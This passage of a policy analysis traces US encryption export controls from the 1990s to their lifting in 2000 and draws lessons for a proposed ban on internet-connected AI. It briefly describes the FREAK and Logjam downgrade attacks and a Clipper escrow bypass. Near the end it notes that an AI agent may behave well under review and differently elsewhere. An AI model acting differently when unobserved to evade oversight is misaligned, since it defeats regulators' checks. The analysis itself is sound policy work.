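Unlike the biologists' safety rules, American limits on encryption did not last once industry became involved. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s, the US government restricted the strength of the encryption that companies could sell abroad. In January 2000, after years of pressure from software companies, privacy groups, Congress and the courts, it lifted most of these restrictions.

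### Why the government treated encryption as a weapon

American intelligence agencies intercept foreign messages, and strong encryption makes them unreadable. The problem was manageable until the 1970s, because the best methods were military secrets and the commercial market was small. Then academics published strong methods, and businesses began to want them. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, quotes a State Department official who warned that exports would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their communications. Encryption was therefore on the US Munitions List, along with missiles, and a company generally needed a State Department licence to export it.

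According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study sponsored by Congress, the controls served to delay the spread of strong encryption and to make companies show their products to the government, which could then influence the designs. Senior intelligence officials expected to lose some of their ability to read foreign messages in the long run anyway, so the controls could only delay this loss.

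### How long it takes to try every key

From 1992, an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, let companies easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. An attacker who intercepts a message can try each key until readable text appears.

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, tried key after key to decrypt a test order sent to the online shop of Netscape, which made the leading web browser. He found the right one in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found a key in eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer. It tried about 830,000 keys a second, so it would have needed 15 days to try them all.

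Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of breaking it. A 56-bit key, the length in the government's own standard for unclassified data, takes 65,536 times as long to break as a 40-bit key. The student's computer would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

The council's committee found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Any fixed limit also gives less protection as computers improve. The committee estimated that trying every key becomes about 1,000 times easier every 15 years.

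The government let banks buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms could usually get licences for encryption stronger than 40 bits. The exemption for banks made sense while banks were the main buyers, but it was harder to justify once ordinary shops began to take payments online.

### Weak software at home as well as abroad

Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and Canada. The version on the internet had only 40-bit keys, because foreigners could download it. Far more Americans used the download because it was easier to get, so the export rule weakened security in the United States. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows worldwide with 40-bit encryption, and the committee expected that many American customers would never replace it.

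Writing a second version cost little, but companies also had to market, support and maintain it. About half of the American industry's sales were abroad, so many companies found it simpler to sell the version with weak encryption to everyone.

Officials also controlled products that contained no encryption but had an interface through which a customer could add it. Someone enforcing a ban on internet-connected AI would have a similar problem, because a customer can connect a browser to a model that the developer sold without internet access.

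Officials even had trouble deciding what counted as an export. In a 1994 letter, the State Department appeared to accept that people could post encryption software on an American computer if the name of its folder changed every few minutes and a notice said the software was only for use in the United States and Canada.

### Lost sales and foreign competitors

Software and computer companies argued that the controls were costing them business, and their trade groups produced several estimates.

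| Who made the estimate | What it covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a National Computer Security Association survey | Known losses in 1993 | $160m |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Revenue at risk because companies could not sell stronger encryption worldwide | $6bn to $9bn |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Annual sales of encryption products at risk in 2000 | $3bn to $6bn |
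| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Sales of related computer systems at risk in 2000 | $30bn to $60bn |

The committee could not determine the size of the market affected by the controls to within a factor of 100. Foreign customers who avoided American suppliers might have objected to the encryption or to the price, and they seldom said which. It was also unclear how much of a lost sale to attribute to the controls when the product was, for example, a word processor, which people bought mainly to write documents. Security officials thought the industry's figures were considerably exaggerated.

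But the committee accepted that losses were at least a few hundred million dollars a year and expected them to grow fast. That minimum, not adjusted for inflation, is about what Anthropic took in every two days in the third quarter of 2026. A ban on connected AI products would therefore meet far more commercial pressure than losses of that size would create.

Foreign competition was still mostly a potential problem. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, including hundreds of foreign ones. The committee looked at the brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found elementary mistakes. One British program, for example, accepted a one-character key. The committee had no reason to think specialist American products were better on average. However, most customers wanted encryption inside software they already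 used, and a government study in January 1996 found no foreign general-purpose software that included it.

The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption around the world. The controls were least effective against some of the government's most important targets, since major powers wrote their own encryption and a hostile state could copy an American program. The committee warned that if the government kept the controls too long, foreign companies would supply the encryption instead, and the government would know less about their products than about American ones.

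The National Research Council's report, published on 30 May 1996, recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them. Companies would be able to export 56-bit products easily if they gave the government full technical details in confidence, and the limit would rise as computers improved. According to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996), the council also wanted more research funding and penalties for using encryption in crime.

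### The Clipper chip

The government had already tried to offer a substitute. In 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key to every chip, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves.

Technologists, civil liberties groups and business leaders fiercely opposed the Clipper chip, as Discourse Magazine recounts. Buying it was voluntary, and few people outside the government wanted a telephone whose calls officials could decrypt. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could tamper with the data that identified the government's spare key, and so keep the strong encryption while preventing investigators from decrypting the calls.

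The administration then used the export rules to promote the same idea. In 1995 it proposed easier exports of 64-bit software if users' keys were held in escrow. From the start of 1997 companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for investigators to recover the keys. In September 1998 the administration dropped that condition and made it easier to export encryption of any strength to certain industries, including finance, health and online commerce (White House, *Administration Updates Encryption Policy*, 1998).

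Singapore's secure browser worked as a substitute for ordinary internet access because it gave civil servants most of what they had lost. The Clipper chip would have given buyers strong encryption, but with a weakness that only the government wanted. OpenAI's offline web may be more like the browser than the chip, at least during training.

### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials ruled that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to "export" the program, a paper about it and even a set of instructions in English.

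Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that the rules violated his freedom of speech. Officials then conceded that he could publish the paper. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. She later ruled that the licensing system was unconstitutional. In December 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged the new rules too. He won again in August 1997, but the judge suspended her order while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

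The appeals court agreed with her by two votes to one on 6 May 1999. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, and that no court could review their decision. The rules also let someone send a printed copy of a program abroad but not the same text on a floppy disk.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew its May ruling in *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The ruling never became a lasting precedent, but it had added to the pressure on the government. A ban on connecting AI to the internet would probably be easier to defend in court because it limits what a computer can reach, whereas a ban on publishing model weights would be closer to Bernstein's case.

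### Why the government gave way

On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that it would drop most of the controls. Cohen, Reno and two other senior officials (1999) told the president in their report, *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century*, that the old balance had become "increasingly difficult" to preserve because online commerce needed strong encryption, foreign products were improving, and software had more ways to spread.

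The Defense Department also needed better encryption, since 95% of its communications used public circuits or commercial products. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999) that his department had written the first draft of the new policy. He thought the old rules were so complicated that they led to mistakes and security risks. He denied that corporate pressure was behind the change, or even that the new policy relaxed the controls.

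Sceptical observers cited by CIOL, a technology news site, thought Clinton and Vice President Gore had acted just before events would have ended the rules anyway. They pointed to the May ruling, the bills in Congress, and lobbying that was starting to hurt the Democrats before the 2000 election. A commentator in Information Security News doubted that Congress was the whole explanation, because opponents in the Senate could have blocked a bill and Clinton had threatened a veto. By then, the security agencies' own needs and the political pressure both favoured relaxing the rules, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

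Janet Reno, the attorney general, acknowledged that more terrorists and criminals would use encryption as a result of the looser export controls. The administration proposed a law to help investigators, but Congress never passed it. The government still conducted a technical review of products before export, required reports on where some of them went, and could refuse certain sales to foreign governments.

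The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), published on 14 January, let companies export any encryption product to private customers and retail products to governments too. Exports to seven countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism remained banned. The 40-bit limit on ordinary software had lasted less than eight years. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) notes that the European Union also ended its internal controls on encryption exports in 2000, and that some American rules remain.

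People still disagree about how much the change helped the economy. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history* credits the government's acceptance of strong encryption with preparing the way for the internet's huge growth in the early 2000s. Bernstein wrote on the cr.yp.to blog (2024) that online commerce was already booming by 1999. If he is right, the controls held back online shopping less than industry had feared.

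### FREAK and Logjam

The controls did further damage 15 years after the government lifted them. The software that protects web connections still offered export-grade encryption, and many website owners never switched it off. This encryption relied on a different kind of key, 512 bits long, which an attacker breaks by solving a mathematical problem instead of trying every key.

Researchers disclosed the first flaw, FREAK, on 3 March 2015. An attacker between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The site would reply with a weak key. Some browsers accepted it even though they had not requested it, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015). Dark Reading's *FREAK Out* reported that an attacker could break such a key in under 12 hours with $50 of rented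 computing, and that the NSA's website still allowed export-grade encryption.

Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported that more than a third of sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable to the attack. One vulnerable server was part of a live online election in New South Wales, Australia. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) found that the server changed its key about once an hour, too often for the researchers' simple factoring methods.

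Logjam followed in May. It exploited a flaw in the shared rules for setting up a secure connection, so even browsers that implemented the rules correctly were vulnerable. Most of the affected servers used the same 512-bit number in their calculations. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, spent a week on preliminary calculations for that number and could then break individual connections in about a minute. They found that 8.4% of the million most popular sites were open to the attack. Many servers had kept the old export option to stay compatible with older software.

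Taking a model offline does not deliberately weaken anyone's software, but a badly designed inspection system could. If regulators required every AI company to build in a remote connection for reading its network logs, hackers would look for that connection too.

### Rivals, copies and outsiders

Foreign competitors and easily copied software weakened the encryption rules, and they would also weaken a moratorium on connecting advanced AI to the internet. Open-weight models are already close to the product that a moratorium would restrict. American companies would again complain that they were losing customers to competitors the rule did not cover.

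The encryption rules tried to control products that companies had already sold and that anyone could copy onto a disk. A rule about training covers models still on the developer's own computers, where customers and pirates can't reach them. The comparison with encryption fits agents on sale much better.

Strong encryption protected the people who bought it and usually harmed nobody else, although it could hide criminals. Lifting the export limit made ordinary users safer, which helped persuade the Defense Department to support the companies. An AI model connected to the internet can help its user while harming a stranger, so security officials have less reason to support lifting a restriction on it.

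They may still support exceptions for defence, as South Korea's financial regulator did when it let banks use outside AI models to look for weaknesses. A regulator could allow this without opening the whole web by letting a model reach only systems whose owners have agreed to it. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could have invited a model to examine its network, but a model could not have broken in during somebody else's test.

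The system that replaced the encryption limits, with a review before export and reports afterwards, might also work for commercial AI agents, though it would be harder to carry out. A reviewer in 2000 could check the length of a program's key and expect it to stay the same after the sale, but an agent that behaves well in a review may behave differently on a website the reviewer never tested.
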